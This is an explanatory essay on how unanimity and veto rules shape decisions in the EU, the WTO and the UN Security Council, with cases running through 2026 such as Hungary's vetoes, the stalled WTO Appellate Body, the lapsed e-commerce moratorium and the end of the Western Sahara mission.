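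Enhanced cooperation lets a group of at least nine members use the EU's institutions to pass laws that bind only themselves. The Council can normally authorise it by qualified majority, but it must be unanimous in foreign policy. Members have used it to create a common patent and a European prosecutor's office. Participants still vote by whatever rule governs the subject, unless they all agree to change it. In 2013 eleven countries won permission to introduce a joint tax on financial transactions. Tax laws require unanimity, so all eleven had to agree, and they never did. For the €90 billion loan, 24 countries could set the terms, but all 27 had to agree to the guarantee because it came from their shared budget.

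Governments can also act outside the EU framework by signing an ordinary treaty. In December 2011 the British prime minister David Cameron blocked an amendment to the EU treaties that would have tightened national budget rules, because he had not obtained the safeguards he wanted for London's financial industry. The other governments wrote a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact, and 25 of the 27 members signed it in March 2012. It would take effect once twelve countries that used the euro had ratified it, so no single parliament could delay it. Such a treaty binds only its signatories and cannot override EU law, so it suits commitments about governments' own conduct but is of little use for changing what the EU itself does.

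Sometimes the majority has issued its own text. Hungary refused to sign joint summit statements on Ukraine twice in March 2025, and according to Joyner's *EU sidesteps Hungary veto, but more Ukraine showdowns loom* (2025), the other members were increasingly happy to go around it. At the June summit the other 26 again put their conclusions in a separate document, promising Ukraine money, weapons and support for membership, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán vetoes joint EU statement on Ukraine* (2025). This does little harm when the text is only a statement, though Nguyen objects that it makes the EU look unable to act as one.

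Lawyers argue most over Article 122, an emergency clause that lets the Council act by qualified majority in severe economic difficulties. In December 2025 the EU used it to keep Russian state assets frozen without the regular unanimous renewals. Supporters see this as legitimate flexibility in a real crisis. Critics say the treaty does not define how severe an emergency must be, so governments could use the clause for almost anything they cannot agree on unanimously. As of April 2026 the EU's court had not annulled any such measure, but the number of lawsuits was growing.

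The EU can also act against the objector. Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, a country that seriously and persistently breaches the EU's values can lose its vote in the Council, but only after the other leaders unanimously find that the breach exists. The EU opened the procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and while both were under suspicion, each could block a finding against the other. It closed the Polish case in 2024, after a change of government, but the Hungarian one stalled. Nguyen thinks Article 7 is the most promising remedy, but concedes that more than one government has always had reason to fear it.

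### Why ending unanimity takes unanimity

The Lisbon Treaty's passerelle clauses (from the French for "footbridge") let the leaders move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority without rewriting the treaties. One clause covers most subjects apart from defence, and a second covers foreign policy without military implications. Every leader must agree to use either clause, and under the general one any national parliament can also block the change within six months. The leaders have never used either clause since the treaty took effect in 2009.

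The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained this kind of deadlock in a 1988 article, *The Joint-Decision Trap*. He compared the European Community with West Germany, where the federal and regional governments had to agree on many programmes. In both, the centre could act only with the unanimous or nearly unanimous consent of its member governments. Scharpf's main point was that the default outcome changes once a policy exists. Before then, failure to agree means having no policy, so everyone who wants one has a reason to compromise. An existing policy continues unless the governments agree to change it, so whoever gains most from it can refuse any change.

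Suppose a country would gain 10 a year from generous farm subsidies and 3 from modest ones. In the first negotiation, it will accept the modest scheme if it must, because 3 is better than nothing. If the generous scheme passes and later proves wasteful, the same country will veto a switch to the modest one, because it would lose 7 a year. The others can buy its consent only by paying it at least that much. Scharpf thought this was why the Community kept spending most of its budget on farm surpluses that few governments would have chosen again.

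The unanimity rule itself stays in place until every government agrees to replace it, so any government that expects to need its veto one day can keep it by withholding its agreement.

Scharpf's article appeared a year after the Single European Act had shown that governments could sometimes get out of the trap. In 1985 a majority was able to call the conference, and the reluctant governments were offered a larger market, which they wanted, in exchange for giving up their vetoes. A passerelle clause, by contrast, cannot be started without the reluctant governments, and they would give up a veto and get nothing in exchange.

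Reformers have therefore made little progress. In 2023 Germany helped to found a group of governments in favour of majority voting in foreign policy, and the group had 11 members by April 2024, according to SWP (2024), a Berlin research institute. On 1 September 2026 Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reported a letter to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, which also had 11 signatories. They were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. Together these countries have about 63% of the EU's population, but a qualified majority requires 15 countries with 65% of the population.

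The signatories asked for less than the headlines implied. They said that they would still seek consensus whenever possible, but that it must not prevent action, "otherwise we will have legitimacy but not strength". Their five principles, which need no change in the law, include making more use of constructive abstention, not linking foreign policy to essentially unrelated matters, and giving valid and well-founded reasons for blocking a decision. Nobody would have the power to judge whether a reason was valid, and Hungary always had a reason to offer. Permanent members of the UN Security Council have explained their vetoes to the General Assembly since 2022 and have continued to use them. The signatories also asked the EU to examine the treaty provisions that allow majority voting. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* described any change as unlikely in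 the short term, because a switch to majority voting would need the consent of all 27 governments.

The reformers' second argument concerns enlargement. The European Commission (2026) told the Parliament that unanimity will be even harder to reach in a larger union. Nuttall lists nine countries seeking to join. If each member independently had a 98% chance of accepting a proposal, adding all nine would cut the chance of unanimous approval from 58% to 48%.

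On 6 October 2026 the Commission published its plans for a union of 30 or more members. It again recommended using the passerelle clauses, this time for sanctions, tax fraud and energy taxes, and suggested majority votes on the intermediate steps of membership talks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). In Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc* (2026), diplomats said governments were unlikely to agree. Nine days later the leaders discussed the plans and "took note" of them in their conclusions, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026). They agreed that the EU must reform before it grows but did not commit to any change in voting. The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real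 strategy* (2026) found no sign of a shift in their approach.

The proposal on membership talks has better prospects than the rest, because the unanimity it would replace is not in the treaties. Every government must agree to admit a country, but not to the steps before admission, as Nikolaos Tzifakis argues in BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?*. Unanimity on those steps rests only on the negotiating framework that governments adopt for each candidate. IEP Berlin's *A Europe that acts* (2026) adds that vetoes have spread in practice to small technical steps that even the frameworks did not foresee. Unanimity spread similarly in the Sejm, where an objection to one law became, by custom, an objection to the whole session.

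The Commission also wants future accession treaties to let the EU suspend the vote of a new member that backslides badly. Existing members would be very unlikely to accept such a clause for themselves, but a candidate may well accept it, because without a treaty it stays outside the EU.

### What the veto protects

Orbán defended his vetoes on principle. *Prime Minister Viktor Orban on common European foreign policy*, from the Embassy of Hungary in Washington, reproduces his reply to German criticism of a Hungarian veto on a text about Israel. He called it "deeply non-European" to blame a country for using a right the treaty gave it, and argued that central European countries see such questions differently from western ones. The general point does not depend on his record, because the EU is a union of states whose voters did not agree to let foreign majorities decide questions of war and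 peace for them.

Small countries would lose the most if qualified majority voting replaced unanimity. Under unanimity, Malta can block a decision just as Germany can, but it has only about a thousandth of the EU's population, so its vote barely affects the population test of a qualified majority. The 13 smallest members could still block a measure together, since only 14 countries would be left in favour and 15 are needed, but all 13 would have to agree. A Franco-German proposal would set both the country and population thresholds at 60%. This would help small members by raising the number of countries needed from 15 to 17, and the lower population threshold would make it harder for a few large countries to block a law.

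Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not sign the September letter, even though they were among Ukraine's strongest supporters and Hungary's vetoes had frustrated them for four years. Presumably they are thinking of a future in which the large western countries want to settle with Russia and a Baltic veto stands in the way. For them the veto is insurance, as in the model of Daßler and colleagues, and they appear to think that keeping it is worth four years of Hungarian obstruction.

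Defenders also expect governments to carry out decisions more faithfully if they have agreed to them. The best evidence comes from September 2015, when the Council decided by qualified majority to move 120,000 asylum seekers from overburdened countries to the rest of the EU. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost, yet Hungary took in nobody and the Czech Republic only a dozen people. In 2020 the court ruled that Hungary, the Czech Republic and Poland had broken the law, but by then the scheme had expired. Maggi and Morelli's model predicts such defiance when a vote harms the losing government more than continued cooperation benefits it. Sanctions would face the same risk if adopted by majority vote, because national customs officers and prosecutors enforce them.

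Governments do not always comply with decisions they have agreed to, either. Hungary agreed in December 2025 to let the €90 billion loan pass and then blocked it. Some of the countries that defied the asylum decision would have vetoed it under unanimity, and then no asylum seekers would have been moved.

The sanctions against Russia are the strongest evidence that a unanimity rule need not cause paralysis. The EU has adopted at least twenty packages since February 2022, according to data.europa.eu's *The EU sanctions tracker*, and each needed Hungary's consent. The other governments cared a great deal about the sanctions and had money and influence to use on Hungary. Orbán wanted to stay in the EU and keep receiving its money, so he had more to gain from delaying a package or securing an exception than from blocking it.

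The exemption Hungary won in 2022 let it keep buying Russian oil through the Druzhba pipeline, and four years later Orbán blocked the loan because of an interruption to that pipeline.

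## Why has the WTO's consensus rule stalled new trade rules?

Other EU governments could often persuade Hungary to drop a veto because they controlled money it wanted. The WTO's 166 members have much less leverage over one another, and any of them can stop a new trade rule by formally objecting to it. Since the WTO opened in 1995, they have completed only two new agreements for the whole membership, one on customs procedures and one on fishing subsidies.

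### The vote that nobody calls

The WTO's founding treaty allows members to make most decisions without consensus. Under Article IX, they first try to reach consensus, as they did under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO replaced. If they fail, they are supposed to vote. Each member has one vote, the EU casts one for each of its member states, and a majority of the votes cast normally decides. Some decisions need a larger majority, such as three-quarters of the members to waive an obligation.

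The GATT provided only for votes and never mentioned consensus, as *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (Ehlermann and Ehring, 2005) points out. Its members gradually stopped voting, and in 1994 they wrote consensus into the treaty that created the WTO. According to *On the Rocks* (Wolfe and Ungphakorn, 2025), WTO members have voted only once, in the summer of 1995, to admit Ecuador. They soon decided that the vote had been a mistake, since there was a consensus for admitting Ecuador anyway. When they deadlocked over the choice of a director-general in 1999, some members suggested a vote, but others feared that it would lead to votes on bigger questions.

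Domestic politics is one reason for this reluctance. A government usually has to get new trade rules through its own parliament, which is harder if other countries have imposed them. Another reason is that a member's voting power would not depend on how much it trades. The smaller half of the membership accounts for at most a few per cent of world trade, so a majority could adopt rules that the largest economies would ignore. Maggi and Morelli's model predicts that members would prefer unanimity in such a case.

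Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, recalls an expectation inherited from the GATT that members would block a consensus only to protect a vital national interest. As with the Luxembourg compromise in the EU, nobody can rule on which interests are vital. Members have also objected on points of procedure. For example, the United States once prevented the WTO's dispute body from adopting its agenda, so Venezuela could not get a panel to hear its complaint about American trade restrictions.

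### Who writes the text

In a 2002 article, *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, the legal scholar Richard Steinberg argued that consensus hides very unequal power. He studied trade rounds, long negotiations that cover many subjects together. Weaker countries had influence at the start, because no round could begin until they accepted its agenda. But the United States and the European Community largely determined how rounds ended. They worked out proposals between themselves, then took them to a few dozen delegations in closed "Green Room" meetings. By the time most members saw a text, changing it meant reopening a bargain among the powerful. A small country could still object, but if it did so alone, it risked losing aid or access to a large market. It might also have too few diplomats to work out how hundreds of pages of text would affect it.

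Steinberg's main example is the end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiation that created the WTO. Many developing countries disliked parts of the package, especially the rules on patents. The United States and the European Community joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that stayed behind would lose its guaranteed access to both markets. Suppose a country gained 10 a year from this access and would lose 3 a year from the patent rules. While the GATT still bound the two large markets, the country would get 10 by refusing the package and 7 by accepting it. After they withdrew, it would get nothing by refusing, so accepting was better. Every country that joined had formally consented, but the two largest economies had changed what would happen to a country that refused.

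Yet poorer members defend consensus more firmly than anyone else. In 2024 the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group told the General Council, where ambassadors run the WTO between ministerial conferences, that the rule was "non-negotiable". They argued that it protects the smallest and poorest members, unlike the weighted voting of the IMF and World Bank. The 2003 conference in Cancún partly supports their argument. African and other poor countries refused the EU's request to open talks on investment, competition policy and government procurement. The conference collapsed, and the following year members dropped all three subjects from the round.

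Developing countries make up most of the WTO's membership, but they may see little to gain from majority voting because the largest economies could ignore a vote they lost. Refusing consent, by contrast, blocks a new rule even if every other member objects. However, a refusal only protects a poor country from new obligations and cannot make a rich one cut its farm subsidies.

Steinberg's argument also suggests why consensus once produced results. If each of the 123 governments in the Uruguay Round had independently had a 98% chance of accepting the package, the chance that all would accept would have been only 8%. They did all accept, in part because the United States and the EU could make refusal very costly. China, India and Brazil have since become large enough to resist that pressure, and the United States and the EU no longer work together as closely.

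### The Doha Round and India's hold on the customs deal

Ministers launched the next round in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001 and planned to finish by the start of 2005. They agreed that no part of the deal would be final until every part was settled. Such a package can make agreement easier, because a country that exports food can accept foreign competition in banking in return for lower farm subsidies abroad. But it also lets a dispute over one item hold up all the others, as happened in the later Polish Sejm. By July 2008 ministers had settled most of the disputed points, but the talks broke down that month, mainly because the United States and India could not agree on how far developing countries might raise tariffs to protect farmers from import surges. In 2015 ministers formally recorded that they disagreed about whether to continue the round.

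Members had meanwhile taken one subject out of the package, and in Bali in December 2013 they adopted the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures. India had a separate worry, that its government's purchases of grain from farmers at fixed prices, for cheap sale to the poor, could break WTO limits on subsidies. The other members promised not to bring legal complaints against existing programmes of this kind while they negotiated a permanent solution, which they hoped to reach by 2017.

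The customs agreement could not take effect until the General Council adopted a further legal text, which was due by 31 July 2014. India, under a newly elected government, refused to join the consensus without more progress on food stocks, although it did not object to the customs rules. In November India reached a settlement with the United States under which the promise would last until members found a permanent solution. The General Council adopted the text two weeks later, and the agreement took effect in 2017.

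This was linkage, and it succeeded. India gave up very little for its guarantee, and the other members lost four months. But they have still not found the permanent solution. The chair of the agriculture negotiations plans another session on it in January 2027, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

The fishing agreement followed a similar course. In 2022 ministers banned subsidies for illegal fishing and for catching certain overfished stocks, but left the larger subsidies that encourage overfishing to a second phase of talks. In December 2024 the chair of those talks reported that every member except India and Indonesia was ready to accept his text.

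### How one member shut down the appeals court

Until 2019 the WTO was better at settling disputes than at making rules. If two members disagreed about whether a trade measure was legal, a panel heard the case, and either side could appeal to the Appellate Body. Three of its seven members heard each appeal, and governments filled vacancies by consensus. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for one of the seven, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. In December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal, and that member's term ended a year later. The Biden administration continued the blockade.

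American officials complained that the Appellate Body had invented obligations, particularly by restricting the duties that countries may charge on imports sold at unfairly low prices. WTO members' reluctance to vote contributed to this grievance, because they can overrule an interpretation of the treaties by a three-quarters majority but never do. Ehlermann and Ehring had warned in 2005 that consensus left members unable to respond to interpretations they disagreed with. Unable to get these interpretations overruled, the United States could still use the consensus rule to block new appointments to the Appellate Body.

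In April 2025 Colombia asked, on behalf of 130 members, to begin filling the Appellate Body's seats. It was the 86th such request, and the United States objected again. Van den Bossche, who once chaired the body, notes that 157 of the 166 members supported the proposal if the EU's 27 states are counted separately. A panel's ruling normally takes effect unless every member rejects it, but not while an appeal is pending. The losing side can now suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body that has no members, which lawyers call appealing "into the void".

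The law firm Steptoe argues, in *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision making*, that ministers could lawfully appoint new members to the court by majority vote. At the time, no government had openly tried this. A vote might restore the court, but it could not make the United States obey the rulings, and it might give the United States a reason to leave the WTO.

### Yaoundé, March 2026

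Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026 with modest hopes. They wanted to adopt a short declaration on WTO reform, with a plan for further talks, and to extend the e-commerce moratorium. Under the moratorium, first agreed in 1998, members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as streamed films and software downloads. They had regularly renewed it, usually for two years at a time, but in 2024 they agreed that it would expire by the end of March 2026.

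Ministers adopted three decisions. Two of them, on small economies and on how food-safety and product standards apply to developing countries, had already won approval in Geneva. The third committed members to continue negotiating on fishing subsidies. The main proposals failed:

| Proposal | Main objections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the e-commerce moratorium | Brazil and Turkey opposed the long extension that the United States wanted | Lapsed |
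| Adopt a reform declaration and work plan | The United States would not accept them without the moratorium, and India opposed a substantive plan | Sent back to Geneva |
| Extend a moratorium on certain complaints about patents and other intellectual property | Two members were not ready to agree | Lapsed |
| Add an investment agreement to the WTO's rulebook | India refused | Not added |

Brazil objected to the final draft on e-commerce, according to Goh (2026) in *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*. It argued that a five-year extension would break with the usual two years, that members had never agreed on what "electronic transmissions" meant, and that a long commitment would limit developing countries' control over their digital economies. Colombia, Bangladesh and India wanted to link any extension to the moratorium on intellectual property complaints, which Colombia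 considered essential for public health.

Goh, who writes for Third World Network, a group critical of rich countries' trade policies, blames the United States. Unnamed participants from Africa, South America and Asia told Goh that Washington had sought a permanent moratorium and tied progress on everything else to it. Washington apparently told African governments that it would extend their preferential access to the American market only if they agreed. This is the kind of pressure Steinberg described, but Washington could not use it on Brazil, which is not part of that scheme.

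In *WTO reform after Yaoundé*, Spisak (2026) of the Centre for European Reform spreads the blame more widely, citing a diplomat who said the reform talks had run into "a US-India wall". The United States wanted members to reconsider the principle that each must treat all the others equally. India opposed a substantive work plan because it thought the larger powers would use reform to weaken consensus and make rules in their own smaller groups.

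The two accounts mostly concern different failures. Third World Network reported that Brazil was open to an extension on certain conditions in December 2025, and Brazil's first objection in Yaoundé was to the length. A two-year renewal might therefore have passed, although India had rejected any extension in December. The United States held out for a longer renewal and then withheld support for the reform declaration, so the same disagreement blocked both the renewal and the declaration. India bears more of the responsibility for the failure of the investment agreement and for the reform plan's lack of substance.

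### What the General Council has done since

The ministers asked their ambassadors in Geneva to finish the work, but the General Council has not yet done so. In May 2026 Turkey told the Council that it would not block a temporary extension, according to a WTO note reprinted in SUFE's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14*. The trade newsletter Geneva Watch (2026) reported that Brazil had also indicated it might reconsider. By September it was still unclear whether the United States would settle for a two-year extension. The October meeting ended without a decision, and the moratorium remained lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

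The reform talks have produced many papers. In June the Council appointed ambassadors to lead discussions on decision-making, development, subsidies and the WTO's basic principles. In October smaller delegations complained that they could not keep up with the meetings, and members were still debating how to organise the talks. On 30 November the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that no area had returned to substantive negotiations. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

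The consensus rule may not be the main cause of this delay. In Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026), the former WTO official Peter Ungphakorn attributes the lack of progress to governments being busy with wars, energy prices and tariffs, and unwilling to make concessions that would cause trouble at home. Majority voting would not make them more willing, but it would stop one reluctant government from holding up the rest.

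### Going ahead without everyone

Members that want new rules can also negotiate a plurilateral agreement, which binds only those that join. If the agreement becomes part of the WTO's rulebook, its parties can use the WTO's staff and dispute procedures. But the treaty allows members to add an agreement to the rulebook "exclusively by consensus", so they cannot hold a vote if consensus fails, and one member outside the group can block the addition. In the EU, a qualified majority can usually authorise a smaller group to go ahead.

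In February 2024, the 126 parties to the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which is meant to make it easier for foreign companies to invest, asked to add it to the WTO rulebook. India blocked the request, and South Africa and Turkey later joined India in opposing it. The agreement now has 131 supporters, including 94 developing economies, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). The United States has not joined the agreement.

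India argues that the whole membership never approved these negotiations, and that members should first settle the Doha issues that matter to developing countries. Van den Bossche thinks India is blocking the agreement over unrelated grievances, since it would impose nothing on India. But India is partly worried about precedent. If any group could add its own rules, the large economies could choose the subjects, and smaller countries might later have to accept terms they had no part in writing. The ACP Group also distrusts plurilateral agreements, but Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up as* (2026) points out that two-thirds of the group's members have joined the one on investment. In September 2026 India proposed principles for safeguards that would have to come first. Experts disagree about whether it is softening its position or only trying to look more flexible.

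In February 2025, India and several other members blocked the addition of a separate agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO rulebook. In Yaoundé, 66 members that account for about 70% of world trade announced that they would apply it among themselves under interim arrangements, and a 67th has since joined. The group includes the EU, China, Japan and Australia. The United States stayed out, reportedly to keep its freedom to regulate at home (Borlini, 2026, *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*). India, Brazil and Pakistan have also not joined.

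Okonjo-Iweala agreed to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives ratifications. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned the agreement's legal status. The United States insisted it was not a WTO agreement at all. Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed her to accept the role and that no WTO rule prevented it. The United States had already launched a separate pact on e-commerce duties in May, and its ambassador said it would not "sit idly and wait for 166 Members", according to Nation Thailand. A business that trades with countries in neither pact has no protection from new duties.

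Members have also built a substitute for the Appellate Body. In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement under a WTO rule that lets the parties to a dispute agree to arbitration. Its arbitrators decided their first appeal in December 2022, in a case about Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. Japan and the United Kingdom joined later, but the United States and India have not. Participants can therefore enforce rulings against each other, but if a country wins a case against the United States, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions.

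Governments most often work around the consensus rule by making trade deals outside the WTO. The number of regional trade agreements in force rose from 283 in 2016 to 380 in January 2026. Small, poor countries are the most likely to miss out, because they have little to offer a partner in return for access to its market. Such deals also work poorly for some subjects. If ten countries stop subsidising their fishing fleets, other countries' fleets can catch the fish they leave. Farm subsidies present a similar problem, because a government cannot cut price support only for the crops a farmer sells to one partner. These workarounds therefore help least with the subjects that most need the whole membership to take part.

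### "Responsible consensus"

In 2024, nine WTO members, including Singapore, Norway, South Korea, Costa Rica and The Gambia, proposed a promise to use consensus responsibly. Members would pursue their national interests while supporting the system as a whole, show flexibility to reach agreement, and negotiate on the basis of facts and evidence. Every member would have kept its power to object.

The EU supported the proposal, saying members were abusing consensus by blocking agreements that would not harm members that did not join them. Turkey replied that nobody had explained how the three conditions would apply in practice. The African and ACP groups pointed out that Article IX contains no word such as "responsible", and feared that adding one would lead to larger changes. The United States suggested calling the idea "responsible tolerance" and starting with procedural matters, but continued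 to block the procedure for appointing Appellate Body members. In July 2024, 122 members discussed decision-making at a retreat and came no closer to agreement.

Members have since put forward many more ideas. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, sorts them by their effect on the consensus rule. For those that affect the treaty text, Naidu also identifies the legal step required, such as an amendment, a formal interpretation, a change to the rules of procedure or an arrangement outside the treaty. Wolfe and Ungphakorn point out that almost all such ideas themselves depend on consensus, in law or in practice. The treaty would let a majority decide many of them, but only if members were willing to vote.

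## What happens when agreement fails on something about to expire?

The WTO's e-commerce moratorium ended in March 2026 only because members could not agree to renew it. A veto keeps things as they are only when that is the default outcome. When a measure expires on a fixed date, a member can end it by vetoing its renewal.

Suppose ten countries run a lighthouse under a unanimity rule, and one of them wants to close it. If their agreement lasts until they change it, that country needs the consent of the other nine. But if the agreement expires every year unless they renew it, that country can close the lighthouse alone by refusing to renew.

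### A peacekeeping mission runs out

Western Sahara is a territory on Africa's Atlantic coast that Spain ruled until the mid-1970s. Morocco controls most of it, and the Polisario Front, which Algeria backs, wants independence. The two sides stopped fighting in 1991, and the Security Council sent a mission, MINURSO, to monitor the ceasefire and organise a referendum. The referendum never took place because Morocco and the Polisario could not agree on who should vote. The ceasefire collapsed in 2020.

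The mission's mandate always had an end date, so every renewal was a chance to change the terms. The United States, which drafts the Council's resolutions on Western Sahara, had the mandate shortened from a year to six months in 2018 to press the parties into talks. In October 2025 it won a one-year renewal that treated Morocco's autonomy plan as a basis for negotiations. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, including Russia, according to *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2797 (2025)* (United Nations, 2025). No renewal had been unanimous since 2017.

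The next vote came on 30 October 2026, a day before the mandate was due to end. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes the two competing drafts. The American draft would have called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty "the only feasible solution", closed the mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission with no referendum to prepare. Eleven members supported it, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft would have extended the existing mandate by a year. It won three votes, with eleven abstentions and the United States against, according to *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (Xinhua, 2026). The mandate ran out at midnight the following day, after 35 years.

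Russia's veto kept the Council from endorsing Moroccan sovereignty, but it also ended the mission six months earlier than the American draft would have, with nothing to replace it. Russia could have avoided the early end by abstaining, as it had the year before. If six of the abstainers had voted for the Russian draft, the United States would have had to accept the extension or veto it. The votes suggest that Russia and the United States each preferred no mission to the other's text, although the American no vote is weak evidence because the Russian draft was failing anyway.

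Morocco gained most from the lapse. Its royal palace welcomed the end of a mission it called an "instrument to internationalize the dispute" and said the Council should drop the conflict from its agenda, according to ABC News' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). The Polisario Front thanked Russia for vetoing the American draft, but called the failure to renew the mission unacceptable. *Irony of Divine Justice* (Bennis, 2026), a Moroccan opinion piece, argues that the veto destroyed Algeria's own insurance policy. The article is partisan and leaves out what the Polisario gained by keeping the Council from ruling out independence. But the side that Russia's veto was meant to help did lose a mission it wanted to keep.

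In November, after the mandate of its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara expired, the UN began sending home about 160 military observers and closing some 13 sites (Associated Press, *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires*, 2026). The Secretary-General's envoy, Staffan de Mistura, kept his job because the Secretary-General appoints him and his post did not depend on the mandate (García, *La ONU confirma que Staffan de Mistura continúa su misión*, 2026).

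The General Assembly held its compulsory debate on the veto on 10 and 11 November. Russia denied that it alone was to blame, and Liechtenstein called the veto a symptom of the UN's wider failure to keep its promises to the people of the territory, according to *La Asamblea General de la ONU debate el veto ruso* (2026) on No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, a Spanish site that campaigns for the Sahrawis. The Nordic countries asked the Council to return to the mission's future soon. The second day ended with speakers still waiting and no date for a third, according to the same site's *La Asamblea General deja sin concluir el debate sobre el veto ruso* (2026). On 20 November the EU repeated its support for the envoy but announced no initiative or timetable (García, 2026, *La Unión Europea reafirma su apoyo a una solución negociada*).

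Permanent members had ended UN missions this way before. China vetoed the renewal of a peacekeeping force in Macedonia in February 1999, weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. Russia vetoed the renewal of the observer mission in Georgia in 2009, the year after it fought a war there.

A member can also use an expiry date to shrink a measure in stages. In 2014 the Security Council allowed UN aid convoys to enter Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. Russia, Syria's ally, could veto each renewal, so the other members gave up two crossings in January 2020 and a third that July. In July 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of the last one. The UN kept using it, but only with the Syrian government's consent.

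### Sanctions that need 27 signatures twice a year

The EU's sanctions on Russia also expire unless they are renewed. The restrictions on Russian banks, energy and trade run out every 31 January and 31 July, and the list of sanctioned people and companies runs out every 15 March and 15 September. Each renewal needs the consent of all 27 governments, so any of them can ask for something in return four times a year.

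Hungary used several renewal deadlines for the EU's sanctions on Russia to win concessions. In January 2025 it held up the renewal of the economic sanctions until the European Commission gave it assurances about energy supplies. In March it agreed to renew the list of sanctioned people only after the other governments had removed four names, including Russia's sports minister. The concessions were small, and the sanctions survived. Hungary needed only to threaten a lapse, because the other governments had far more to lose from one than from dropping a few names.

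Frequent renewal also raises the risk that sanctions lapse. If each renewal independently had a 98% chance of passing, sanctions renewed twice a year would have a 67% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 82% for sanctions renewed once a year. In fact, every renewal of the economic sanctions passed between 2015 and 2025, perhaps because the chance of passing was higher than 98% or because the other governments worked hard to raise it.

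Nothing obliges the EU to set these expiry dates. Johannes Schäffer points out in Verfassungsblog's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (2025) that the EU's own guidelines do not make expiry the standard, and he thinks the dates "simply ensure veto continuity". He would instead end sanctions when the target meets stated conditions. He would also return to the two steps in the treaties, in which governments agree unanimously on an approach and then adopt the detailed measures by qualified majority. In practice they write the details into the unanimous decision and adopt both at the same meeting, which lets one government hold up a detail. Under Schäffer's plan, Hungary would have kept its veto over the approach but lost it over the list of names.

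The expiry dates do prevent the government most hostile to Russia from keeping the sanctions in place by vetoing their removal, though they also let the least hostile one end them by refusing renewal. In 2014 several governments had doubts about sanctions, and they would have found it harder to agree to them if Poland or Estonia could then have kept them in place indefinitely.

An example with invented numbers shows why expiry makes the first agreement easier. A government expects a measure to be worth 2 to it this year. It thinks the measure has a two-thirds chance of being worth 2 again next year and a one-third chance of being worth −10. If the measure is open-ended and others can block its repeal, its expected value over the two years is 2 + 4/3 − 10/3, or zero. If the government can let the measure lapse when its value turns negative, the expected value is about 3.3.

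### Taking the frozen assets out of the cycle

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The freeze was part of the sanctions, which came up for renewal every six months. A single government's refusal could have released the money, even if the other 26 wanted to use it to support Ukraine or as a bargaining chip in peace talks.

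On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU used Article 122, the emergency clause, to ban the return of the assets. The ban passed by qualified majority and has no six-monthly expiry date. Hungary and Slovakia opposed it, and Orbán publicly denounced it as an attack on unanimity, but they lacked the votes to stop it. Daniel Gros's statement, in a piece for IEP@BU, that Hungary and its partners chose not to object is therefore misleading.

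Before the change, one government could have freed the assets by refusing to renew the freeze. Now they stay frozen unless the Commission proposes to release them and a qualified majority agrees. The rest of the sanctions on Russia still had to be renewed every six months.

### Sanctions that return by themselves

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a similar reversal from the start. Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The United States and its European allies worried that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, addressed this with a procedure known as snapback.

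Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions came back. The resolution needed nine votes and no veto, so France, the United Kingdom or the United States could each bring the sanctions back by voting no. If no member proposed the resolution, the Council's president had to.

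Council members disagreed over who could start the procedure. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that it could because resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disputed its right to do so, and the Council took no action. The United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but almost every other government continued to act as if they were not.

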